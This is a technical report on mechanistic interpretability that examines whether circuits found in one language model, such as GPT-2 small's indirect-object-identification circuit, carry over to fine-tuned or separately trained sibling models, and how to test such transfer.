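# Whether a circuit found in one language model transfers to a similar model, and how to test it

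## What a circuit is and what it means for two models to be siblings

A circuit is a small set of a language model's internal components that together produce one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their answers internally, usually find a circuit by studying one model. But developers keep releasing relatives of older models, so researchers who have found a circuit want to know whether the same components do the same job in a similar model. In this report, the source model is the one in which researchers first found the circuit, and the target model is the new one.

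### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and one MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron", a small ordinary neural network that works on each token position separately). In this report, "components" means these heads and MLP blocks.

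*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this machinery in terms that much circuit research relies on. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every component reads its input from the current vector and writes its output by adding it to that vector. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of all the outputs so far. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token, with a higher logit meaning a more probable token.

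Because the outputs are summed, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9. An experimenter can also remove one head's output from the sum, or replace it with a different one, and see what changes downstream.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one token position to another. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key at the current position and each earlier one. When a position's key matches the query well, the head gives that position a large share of its attention and copies a transformed version of the information there, called the value, to the current position.

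A head's address, or head index, gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so L9.H6 is head 6 in layer 9. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards but popular with circuit researchers, has 12 layers of 12 heads, numbered L0.H0 to L11.H11. The model computes its layers in numerical order, but the head number is only a label, because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the model's output.

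### A worked circuit: indirect object identification

When GPT-2 small is given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) scored the model by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

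| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2.H2, L4.H11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | L0.H1, L0.H10, L3.H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction heads | L5.H5, L5.H8, L5.H9, L6.H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write a similar pointer, using the previous token heads' record |
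| S-inhibition heads | L7.H3, L7.H9, L8.H6, L8.H10 | At the final "to", fetch the pointer and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9.H6, L9.H9, L10.H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | L10.H7, L11.H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

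The early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, the middle heads pass that fact to the end of the sentence, and the late heads copy whichever name is left. The middle heads mostly pass on the position of "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the replacement reversed the information about where "John" first stood but kept the name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". When the replacement scrambled the name but kept the position, the difference fell only to 2.45.

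When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by just 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They had expected the behaviour to collapse. A head can thus contribute heavily when the model runs normally, yet removing it may barely change the output, which makes it harder to say which heads make up the circuit.

The 26 heads on the list also depend on other parts of the model, which differ between models. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in all their main experiments, and when they disabled every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

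### How researchers find the heads that matter

All the methods intervene on the model and measure the effect on the logit difference. The simplest is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. To ablate L9.H9, one can set its output to zero or to its average over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated, so that no answer is right. This average preserves the information that the head is outputting a name, but not which name. They preferred it to zeros, which gave noisy results. The choice of replacement can change which circuit a search returns.

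Activation patching is more targeted. It copies a component's output from one run of the model into another, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence, where the answer is "Mary", and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".
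3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the one saved from the clean run.

If the third run shifts the model back towards "Mary", that head carries information about which name is repeated. The usual score is 0 when patching changes nothing and 1 when it fully restores the clean result. One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching clean outputs into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted outputs into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Where one head can stand in for another, as with the backup name movers, a component may be sufficient without being necessary.

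Patching heads one at a time also misses some of the heads in a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda tried it on IOI with corrupted sentences like the one above, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that recovering the whole circuit requires a lot of manual inspection and path patching, a finer-grained method.

Ordinary patching lets a changed output affect everything downstream, so it cannot distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that acts through other heads. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route. To test whether L8.H6 acts on the queries of the name movers, the experimenter runs the Mary and John sentence, holds every other head at its original output, and gives L8.H6 the output it would have had on a sentence with three unrelated names. The experimenter records the queries the name movers would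 now compute, then runs the Mary and John sentence again with only those queries changed. A large fall in the logit difference means the route matters. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that feed the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued towards the early layers.

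The trouble with all this is cost. Each patch needs at least one further run of the model, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small alone. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. For a component whose output is a, and a score L such as the logit difference,

estimated effect = (a on the corrupted sentence − a on the clean sentence) · (gradient of L with respect to a)

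The gradient is how fast the gap between "Mary" and "John" would change if L9.H9's output moved a little, and the bracket is how far that output moves between the two sentences. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains how to get these numbers for every component or connection at once from two forward runs and one backward run. On average over three tasks, the resulting estimates matched published circuits better than a slower search built on real patching did. However, they were poor estimates of the real patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation strings, estimated and real effects correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27).

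One reason is that the gradient at a single point can be near zero even though the score changes substantially elsewhere between the corrupted and the clean input. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two inputs (five in their experiments), a method they call edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). On several tasks, it found better circuits than the single-gradient version with modestly more compute.

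### Faithfulness and overlap

"Better" here means more faithful. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left working. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the performance measure, C the circuit with everything else ablated, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Take invented figures for the Mary and John sentence. The full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of what there is to recover. A score of 0 means that it recovers nothing. Scores above 1 are possible, for instance if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do.

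Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their 26 heads, but they compared the circuit's score directly with the full model's (3.10 against 3.56), without subtracting the empty model's score. Such percentages deserve some caution, because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the measurement method significantly changed a circuit's score.

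Faithfulness concerns one circuit in one model. To compare the components of two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 heads with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33, because they contain 30 different heads in total. Scores range from 0 for circuits that share no components to 1 for identical circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies this measure to circuits for different tasks.

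Besides their full IOI circuit of 26 heads, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller one with no backup heads, no negative name movers and only the clearest of the duplicate token and induction heads. By their group counts, the smaller circuit has 13 heads, all of them among the 26, so the Jaccard overlap is 13/26, or 0.5. The smaller circuit did at least as well on faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46. The full circuit did better in other tests, which disabled whole groups of heads. Two circuits for the same behaviour in the same model can therefore have an overlap of only 0.5 and both score well on the standard measure. Hanna and colleagues also found circuits that overlapped heavily with a known circuit but were still not very faithful. Both results matter when interpreting an overlap of 0.5 between circuits from two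 different models.

### Two kinds of sibling

Developers make a chat model in stages by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what every head and MLP block computes. In pretraining, they typically start from random weights and train the model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In instruction tuning, they train the same weights further on example requests paired with good answers, often with another stage that rewards the replies people prefer. Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 2B IT are a base model and its instruction-tuned version, as are Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

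Instruction tuning of this kind doesn't add or move heads. Head L17.H5 in an instruct model started with the weights of L17.H5 in the base model and differs from it only by what later training changed. Models that descend from the same pretrained weights in this way are siblings with shared weights. Two fine-tunes of one base model also count, even if different companies made them.

Separately trained siblings have the same or a similar architecture, but their training started from different weights. Both may have an attention head at L17.H5 (layer 17, head 5), but the shared position is the only connection between the two heads.

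That need not mean the circuit is absent. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model that OpenAI trained separately, and found all the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. The heads that copy the name were at addresses such as L15.H14, L16.H15 and L18.H5, which do not exist in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. The negative name movers also behaved slightly differently. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, while the one in GPT-2 medium, L19.H1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name. Because the two models differ in size, this is not a clean test of siblings with identical architecture, but it shows that an algorithm can recur at different addresses.

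Whether a circuit transfers depends largely on which kind of sibling the target model is. If the two models share weights, the source model's head indices are a good first guess to test. If they were trained separately, there is no such reason to expect the indices to match, though heads with the same roles may well appear. Product names are a poor guide to which case applies, because models of different sizes in one family often have separate weights, and a fine-tune sold under an unrelated name may be built from a familiar base model's weights.

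The difference matters in practice because people build tools on particular heads. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, and a monitor can take such readings while the model is in use. An edit changes what chosen components do. For example, Merullo and colleagues adjusted four attention heads in GPT-2 medium, which raised the model's accuracy at naming an object's colour from 49.6% to 93.7%. To repeat that edit in a separately trained model, someone would first have to find the heads that play the same roles there. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes existing search methods as resource-intensive and hard to scale. But skipping the search is risky because a probe that reads the wrong head will often still return a plausible number, and whoever relies on it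 may get no warning that it needs rebuilding.

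## Stating what would count as transfer

Suppose someone trains a second GPT-2 small on the same text but from new random starting weights, and it also finishes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Whether the IOI circuit has transferred to the new model depends on the definition of "transferred", which people use for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What it means for the name movers L9.H6, L9.H9 and L10.H0 | What would refute it |
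|---|---|---|
| Same index | The heads at these three addresses copy "Mary" in the retrained model too | L9.H9 does something else, and another head, say L9.H2, does the copying |
| Same depth | The copying heads are in layers 9 and 10, or 75% to 83% of the way through a model with a different number of layers | The copying heads are in layer 5 |
| Same roles | Somewhere in the model, some heads copy "Mary" and earlier heads steer them away from "John" | No head copies the name, or nothing resembling an S-inhibition head feeds the ones that do |
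| Same algorithm | The model finds the repeated name, rules it out and copies the other one, using whatever components it has | The model arrives at "Mary" by some other procedure |

The claims get weaker from top to bottom only if the same-index and same-depth claims also require the heads to have the same roles. Suppose a search returned L9.H9 in both models, but the head copied names in one and detected duplicates in the other. The two lists of heads would overlap, but the circuit would not have transferred in any useful sense.

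Some of these refutations are harder to obtain than they look. If ablating L9.H9 in the retrained model barely changes the answer, that doesn't refute the same-index claim, because backup heads could be compensating, as they do in GPT-2 small. A more informative test is to check where the head attends and whether patching its output changes the answer, and then to look for other heads that do the copying.

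The same-depth claim needs a tolerance fixed in advance. The copying heads that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium are 63% to 75% of the way through its 24 layers. Whether that matches GPT-2 small depends on the tolerance, so anyone who picks it after seeing the numbers can get either answer. The same-roles claim also depends on how finely one defines a role. The negative name movers in the two GPT-2 models attend to different words, so they could count as having the same role or different ones.

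A correct answer is very weak evidence for the same-algorithm claim, since any procedure that works would produce it. Testing the claim requires intervening on the intermediate steps. For example, reversing the position information in the S-inhibition heads flips GPT-2 small's answer. If the retrained model kept its answer after the same reversal but lost it when the name information was scrambled, it would be ruling out "John" by name. That counts as the same algorithm if the algorithm is described as "rule out the repeated name", but not if it is described as "rule out the name at the repeated position", so whoever makes the claim has to write the steps down first.

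### Why head numbers don't carry over between separately trained models

For the retrained GPT-2 small, there is no basis for expecting the same indices. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the output of an attention layer with h heads as a sum:

Attn(X) = Σᵢ softmax( X W_Q,i (X W_K,i)ᵀ / √d ) X W_V,i W_O,i, for i = 1 to h

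Each row of X is the layer's input vector at one token position. The matrices W_Q,i, W_K,i and W_V,i produce head i's queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each query. The softmax turns the match scores between queries and keys into attention weights, and W_O,i converts the weighted sum of the values into the head's output.

The number i only indicates which weights to use. Let π be any reordering of the numbers 1 to h, and build a new layer by giving slot i the four matrices that were in slot π(i):

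W′_Q,i = W_Q,π(i),  W′_K,i = W_K,π(i),  W′_V,i = W_V,π(i),  W′_O,i = W_O,π(i)

The new layer adds up the same terms in a different order, so

Attn′(X) = Σᵢ head_π(i)(X) = Σⱼ head_j(X) = Attn(X)

If someone swapped all the weights of L9.H9 and L9.H2 in GPT-2 small, the model would behave identically on every input, but the published circuit would have a wrong entry. Each layer's heads have 12! = 479,001,600 orderings. Since the ordering in each of the 12 layers is independent, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ ways to number the heads of the same model.

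So far this shows only that the numbers are interchangeable in a finished model, not that training is equally likely to put a name mover at any of them. Developers normally draw the initial weights of every head in a layer from the same random distribution, so any ordering of a given set of initial heads is as likely as any other. The training rule also treats the heads alike, so swapping two of them before training on the same data would produce the original trained model with those two heads swapped. A head that becomes a name mover in layer 9 is therefore equally likely to have any of the 12 numbers. Even if the retrained model also had two name movers in layer 9 and one in layer 10, the chance of their being H6, H9 and H0 would be 1 in 792 (66 possible pairs in layer 9, times 12 heads in layer 10).

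Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, also says that head positions are arbitrary, except in a few experimental architectures. In those, neighbouring heads are related to each other, so their order has some meaning.

### Shared keys, layer order and shared weights

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads with their own queries share one set of keys and values. A head can't move on its own to a slot that uses different keys and values, so individual heads can be reordered only within their sharing group, as *LEMON* notes (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026). Whole groups can also trade places if their keys and values move with them. A layer with eight heads in four groups of two therefore has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 permitted orderings, compared with 40,320 if all eight heads could move freely. Any head can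 still end up at any of the eight indices, so the argument against the same-index claim holds. But heads that share keys and values in one model must stay together in any valid relabelling, which rules out many candidate matches.

Layers are different because they run in sequence. If someone swapped layers 7 and 9 of GPT-2 small, the name movers in layer 9 would run before the S-inhibition heads in layer 7 that steer them. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of his paper, therefore treats the layer as something that might generalise and the head number as something that won't. The S-inhibition heads have to come before the name movers, but layers 4 and 6 would satisfy that as well as layers 7 and 9 do, so the same-depth claim has to be tested empirically.

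The argument also doesn't apply to siblings with shared weights, because it relies on each model getting its own random start. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-2 small would start from weights in which L9.H9 is already a name mover. Moving that role to L9.H2 would mean rewriting both heads, and the reordered model would do no better on the training objective. Instruction tuning could still change what L9.H9 does, or make the model rely on it less. Similarly, Li and Shen describe merging models by combining their weights as much harder for separately trained models than for fine-tunes, because separate training often takes the weights to quite different regions.

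### A comparison at matched positions

Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured how little the heads at matching addresses can have in common. They wanted a monitor that detects hallucinations (here, statements that the source text doesn't support) from a model's attention, and that works on new models without retraining. They compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B. The two come from different developers, but both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, they computed how much it looks back at the prompt when the model produces a given token:

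ρ = a_prompt / (a_prompt + a_response)

Here a_prompt is the head's average attention to a token of the prompt, and a_response is its average attention to a token of the response so far. A low ρ means the head is mostly attending to what the model has just written, which earlier work had linked to hallucination.

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both had to describe a restaurant in Santa Barbara from a data record. The record lists it as closed on Mondays, yet both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", ρ has 1,024 values in each model, one per head. If heads with the same layer and head number did the same job, their values should be correlated across the two models, but the correlation was only 0.04. At L30.H13, ρ was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the comparison on 104 hallucinated words shared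 by the two models, and the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

This is good evidence against the same-index claim for this pair of models, but the feature measures where a head attends, and a head can attend to something without affecting the answer. The two responses also differ in wording, which would lower the correlation somewhat even if one model had written both. And the architectures are similar but not identical, since Mistral-7B uses grouped-query attention and Llama-2-7B doesn't. The result is also weak evidence about depth. If late layers attended to the prompt more than early ones in both models, for example, that alone would have raised the correlation, however the heads were numbered within each layer. Any such increase must have been small, although large differences between heads in the same layer might be hiding a shared pattern.

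If head numbers are arbitrary, one fix is to renumber one model's heads to match the other's. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried this and concluded that it isn't enough. They paired layers by relative depth, then matched heads one to one within each pair of layers to minimize the total difference in their average ρ. Using six models, they trained a simple classifier on the renumbered values from five and tested it on the sixth. They scored each detector on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

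| Detector | Average score on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Classifier on ρ, original head numbers | 51.5 |
| Classifier on ρ, heads renumbered | 57.1 |
| The model's own token probabilities, no heads at all | 59.8 |
| LEMON, two versions | 67.8 and 69.4 |

LEMON applies the same operations to every head and then averages over all heads, so the order of heads within a layer can't affect its result.

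The comparison with LEMON is a weak argument against renumbering in general. Matching heads by average ρ alone is crude, because two heads with the same average can have quite different functions. LEMON also receives much richer information from the attention patterns between tokens and the token probabilities. In a fairer test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues kept LEMON's inputs but replaced its main processing step with an ordinary network that depends on head positions, and the score fell to 58.7. So relying on head positions does hurt a monitor on unseen models, but matching heads by their causal roles might still work better.

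Li and Shen give a different reason to think that renumbering is not enough. They took pairs of EleutherAI's Pythia models, one trained on the original dataset and the other on a version without duplicates, and blended their weights in various proportions. If corresponding weights did the same job, the blend should predict text about as well as the two models it came from. For the pair with 160 million parameters, the blend's prediction loss rose by up to 6.28 above the two models' average. Li and Shen then chose the best-matching order of heads, along with a matching order inside the MLP blocks and a rotation of the residual stream, but the rise was still 6.04. It fell to 0.18 only when they also adjusted the rotation and the coordinates inside each head by training directly on the blend's loss.

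Two separately trained models can thus differ in the order of their heads and in the directions in which their vectors encode information. Finding the right head in the target model may therefore not be enough to transfer a probe or an edit. For example, a probe that reads one direction in L9.H9's output would need refitting even after someone had located the head that plays the same role in the target model.

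### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott gives a broader list of five ways in which two circuits might be "the same", which he calls axes of correspondence. He borrows the idea from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell and researchers compare cells by function, connections, gene expression and other properties. He measured two of the five axes on heads that attend to the previous token.

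| Axis | Two circuits correspond if their components ... | Result for previous-token attention in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, so that disabling them has similar effects | No measurement |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Close agreement |
| Positional | have similar absolute or relative depth | Weak agreement |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | No measurement |
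| Configurational | occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space | No measurement |

The same-depth claim concerns the positional axis, and the same-roles claim combines the functional and relational axes. Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as the same, though matches on the other axes add confidence. He considers induction heads a promising case because earlier studies had found them in models of many sizes, where they formed at similar points in training, appeared at similar relative depths, and always worked with previous token heads.

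For his own experiment, Trott used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions trained from different random seeds, that is, from different random starting weights. He gave them sentences from ten English stories and scored every head by

R = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ A(i, i−1), for i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token just before it. A head that always looked one token back would score 1. He repeated this at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 training steps, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

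Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. In larger models, the attention appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. Trott also reports average correlations between the models' curves of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes, but these are weaker evidence of similarity than they might seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly.

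Position was less regular. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Positions agreed little between model sizes, although the score tended somewhat to peak around the middle layers. These models are about as closely related as separately trained models can be, and previous-token heads are about the simplest kind. If even these heads shift by a layer in a six-layer model, a same-depth claim about the retrained GPT-2 small should cover a range of layers rather than layer 9 exactly.

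Trott's study is a workshop paper, and he says he measured attention, not causal function. A head that attended to the previous token but wrote nothing an induction head could use would get the same score. The axis with the best result is also of little help to someone with a finished model. It predicts when a head should appear in training, but the user wants to know where the head is, and most developers don't release the checkpoints needed to check the timing.

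Trott argues that researchers would need such a scheme even if automatic methods could search each new model, because they would still need terms to describe how the resulting circuits agree or differ. That seems right, since two searches produce two lists of heads, and someone still has to decide what kind of agreement between them matters.

### Deciding whether two models run the same algorithm

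The same-algorithm claim is awkward to test because it requires a written description of the algorithm, and several descriptions can fit one circuit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without writing such a description. They call a description of the algorithm an interpretation, and they call any model it correctly describes an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To measure partial equivalence, they find the distance from each implementation of either interpretation to the closest implementation of the other, and take the largest of these distances.

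The result depends heavily on how detailed the interpretations are. If an interpretation of GPT-2 small specifies every weight, then GPT-2 small is its only implementation and the retrained model can't share it. If the interpretation is just "output the name that occurs once", every model that gets the sentences right shares it. Sun and Toneva capture this with a quantity they call interpretive compression, κ, which is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. They prove, under several assumptions, that

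gap between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + error terms

where d measures how much the two models' internal activations differ. With a very general interpretation κ is large, so similar activations guarantee almost nothing about the algorithm.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so their method, Congruity, works with samples:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. The circuit is intact, so the variants should run the same algorithm as the original.
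2. Run the variants on the same inputs and measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's.
3. For each model, check whether two of its own variants are closer to each other than to a variant of the other model.
4. Repeat this n times, let s be the number of checks that come out "yes", and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two checks, so s/n lies between 0 and 2. If a model's own variants are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0, meaning the activations separate the two models perfectly. If they are closer only half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1.

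Sun and Toneva first tested this method on small transformers they built by hand, so they knew which ones used the same algorithm. The transformers check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They use six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Comparisons among the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a match.

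They then turned to IOI, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one that was consistent across the Pythia models. The congruity scores mostly fit these findings, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two.

Congruity would provide a definite test of whether the retrained GPT-2 small uses the same algorithm as the original, with a score between 0 and 1. Researchers would still have to find the circuit themselves. To make the variants for IOI, Sun and Toneva altered components outside circuits that other researchers had already located in each model. The score also doesn't include the locations of components, so researchers can't use it to choose which head to probe or edit.

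The IOI result is also a less demanding test than the hand-built one. GPT-2 and Pythia come from different developers and were trained on different text, so their activations might differ on this task even if they ran the same algorithm. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the model family, one would need to test whether two unrelated families known to solve a task in the same way score high. The existing results also include exceptions, with Pythia-160M scoring unusually high against GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M against GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name movers in these models might have something in common, but they don't have an explanation.

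## What has been found in models that share pretrained weights

In tests of several behaviours, mostly in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually left the circuit at the same heads. The connections between the heads are less stable, and the size of a head's effect can change a lot even when the head stays in the circuit.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B and three descendants

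In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B, Meta's 2023 base model, keeps track of objects. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and then completes "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gave the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

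Prakash and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer and found a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head separately at each token position where it acts. The circuit finds the right object by its place in the list. Twenty "position detectors" identify Box F's position in the list, apparently with help from five "structure readers" whose exact function the researchers couldn't establish. Seven "position transmitters" carry the position to the end of the prompt, where 40 "value fetchers" use it to attend to "apple" and copy it.

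The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tunes of Llama-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average. One of the three, Goat-7B, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small corrections that are added to them. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Further training | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
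|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Users' conversations with a chatbot | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | The same arithmetic, all weights adjusted | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got at most 1% right in any of the models, so keeping just any 72 heads doesn't produce this result. In Goat-7B, the original 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B model. Arithmetic training had therefore improved these heads at a non-arithmetic task, although Goat-7B needed other heads as well to reach 82%.

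The heads also kept their roles. The team tested this by patching in head outputs from prompts that differed in one respect, such as the correct object's position in the list. All four models tended to name the object at the new position when the position detectors or transmitters were patched, and the object from the other prompt when the value fetchers were patched.

To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models. They gave Goat-7B and Llama-7B the same prompt and copied the outputs of chosen heads in Goat-7B into the heads with the same indices in Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of Goat-7B's, and the same operation worked with FLoat-7B. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped, though less. Llama-7B could not have used the copied vectors if the two models had encoded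 positions and objects in different directions.

This is stronger evidence of correspondence than a matching list of heads, because it shows that the base model can use the fine-tuned heads' outputs as they are. Outputs passed between separately trained models would probably need to be translated first. The study covers only one task, and all three fine-tunes come from the same base model.

### Base and instruct versions of three model families

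*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where instruction tuning changes the model's answer, whereas fine-tuning made the Llama-7B models better at something they could already do. Each prompt states something false and then repeats the statement with the last word missing: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can complete it with "basketball", from the prompt, or "soccer", from memory. Earlier work had traced this choice to "context heads", which push towards the prompt's answer, and "memory heads", which push towards the remembered one.

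They wanted to know whether instruction tuning rewires this circuit, so that new heads take over, or gates it, so that the same heads act with different strength. They decided in advance that a head overlap (Jaccard) above 0.6 would count as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring. They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift the gap between the two answers' logits, and compared the top ten heads of each kind in the base and instruct models. They ranked the connections separately with EAP-IG and compared the top 50.

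| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the false sentence, base | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, instruct | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Overlap of heads | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Overlap of connections | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Median layer of the top heads, base and instruct | 24 and 22 | 32 and 31 | 28 and 28 |
| Effect of ablating five context heads, base | −31 points | −41 points | −83 points |
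| The same, instruct | −10 points | −12 points | −34 points |

The behaviour changed greatly, but most of the heads involved stayed the same. Two random lists of ten heads would rarely overlap by more than 0.05, so chance does not explain the overlap. Only two or three heads in each family switched between favouring the answer in the prompt and favouring the answer from memory.

Although instruction tuning is meant to make models do what the user says, the instruct models followed false claims less often than the base models did, mainly when the claims were bare assertions. When the false claim came as a short passage with made-up evidence, both base and instruct models followed it at least 88% of the time. The top ten heads still overlapped by 0.67 or more on these longer prompts.

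Because gradient scores are only estimates, Pandere and colleagues also intervened on the heads. In each of the six models they amplified, averaged out or zeroed either the context heads or the memory heads, after predicting which way the answers would move. All 36 predictions were right. Their estimate of a one in 2³⁶ chance of this happening by luck treats the tests as independent, but zeroing and averaging out the same five heads are nearly the same experiment. More convincingly, ablating five random heads from the upper half of the network changed the share of prompt-following answers by 3 points or less on average, far less than ablating the context heads did. The memory heads had weaker effects, which were not clearly larger than those of the random heads in either Llama model.

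### Whether tools built on a base model carry over

Pandere and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that steering methods, probes and other tools calibrated on a base model should transfer directly to its instruct version.

Qwen's score is right at the paper's 0.6 threshold. It is the average of 0.67 for context heads and 0.54 for memory heads, which correspond to eight and seven shared heads in lists of ten. A difference of one shared head therefore separates "gating" from the undecided range. With lists of 20 heads, Qwen's overlap on the short prompts is 0.54. Even 0.54 is far above chance, so none of this suggests that the circuit moved. But across the three families, between one and three of the top ten heads dropped off the list after tuning, so a probe that reads one particular head could well be reading one that dropped off.

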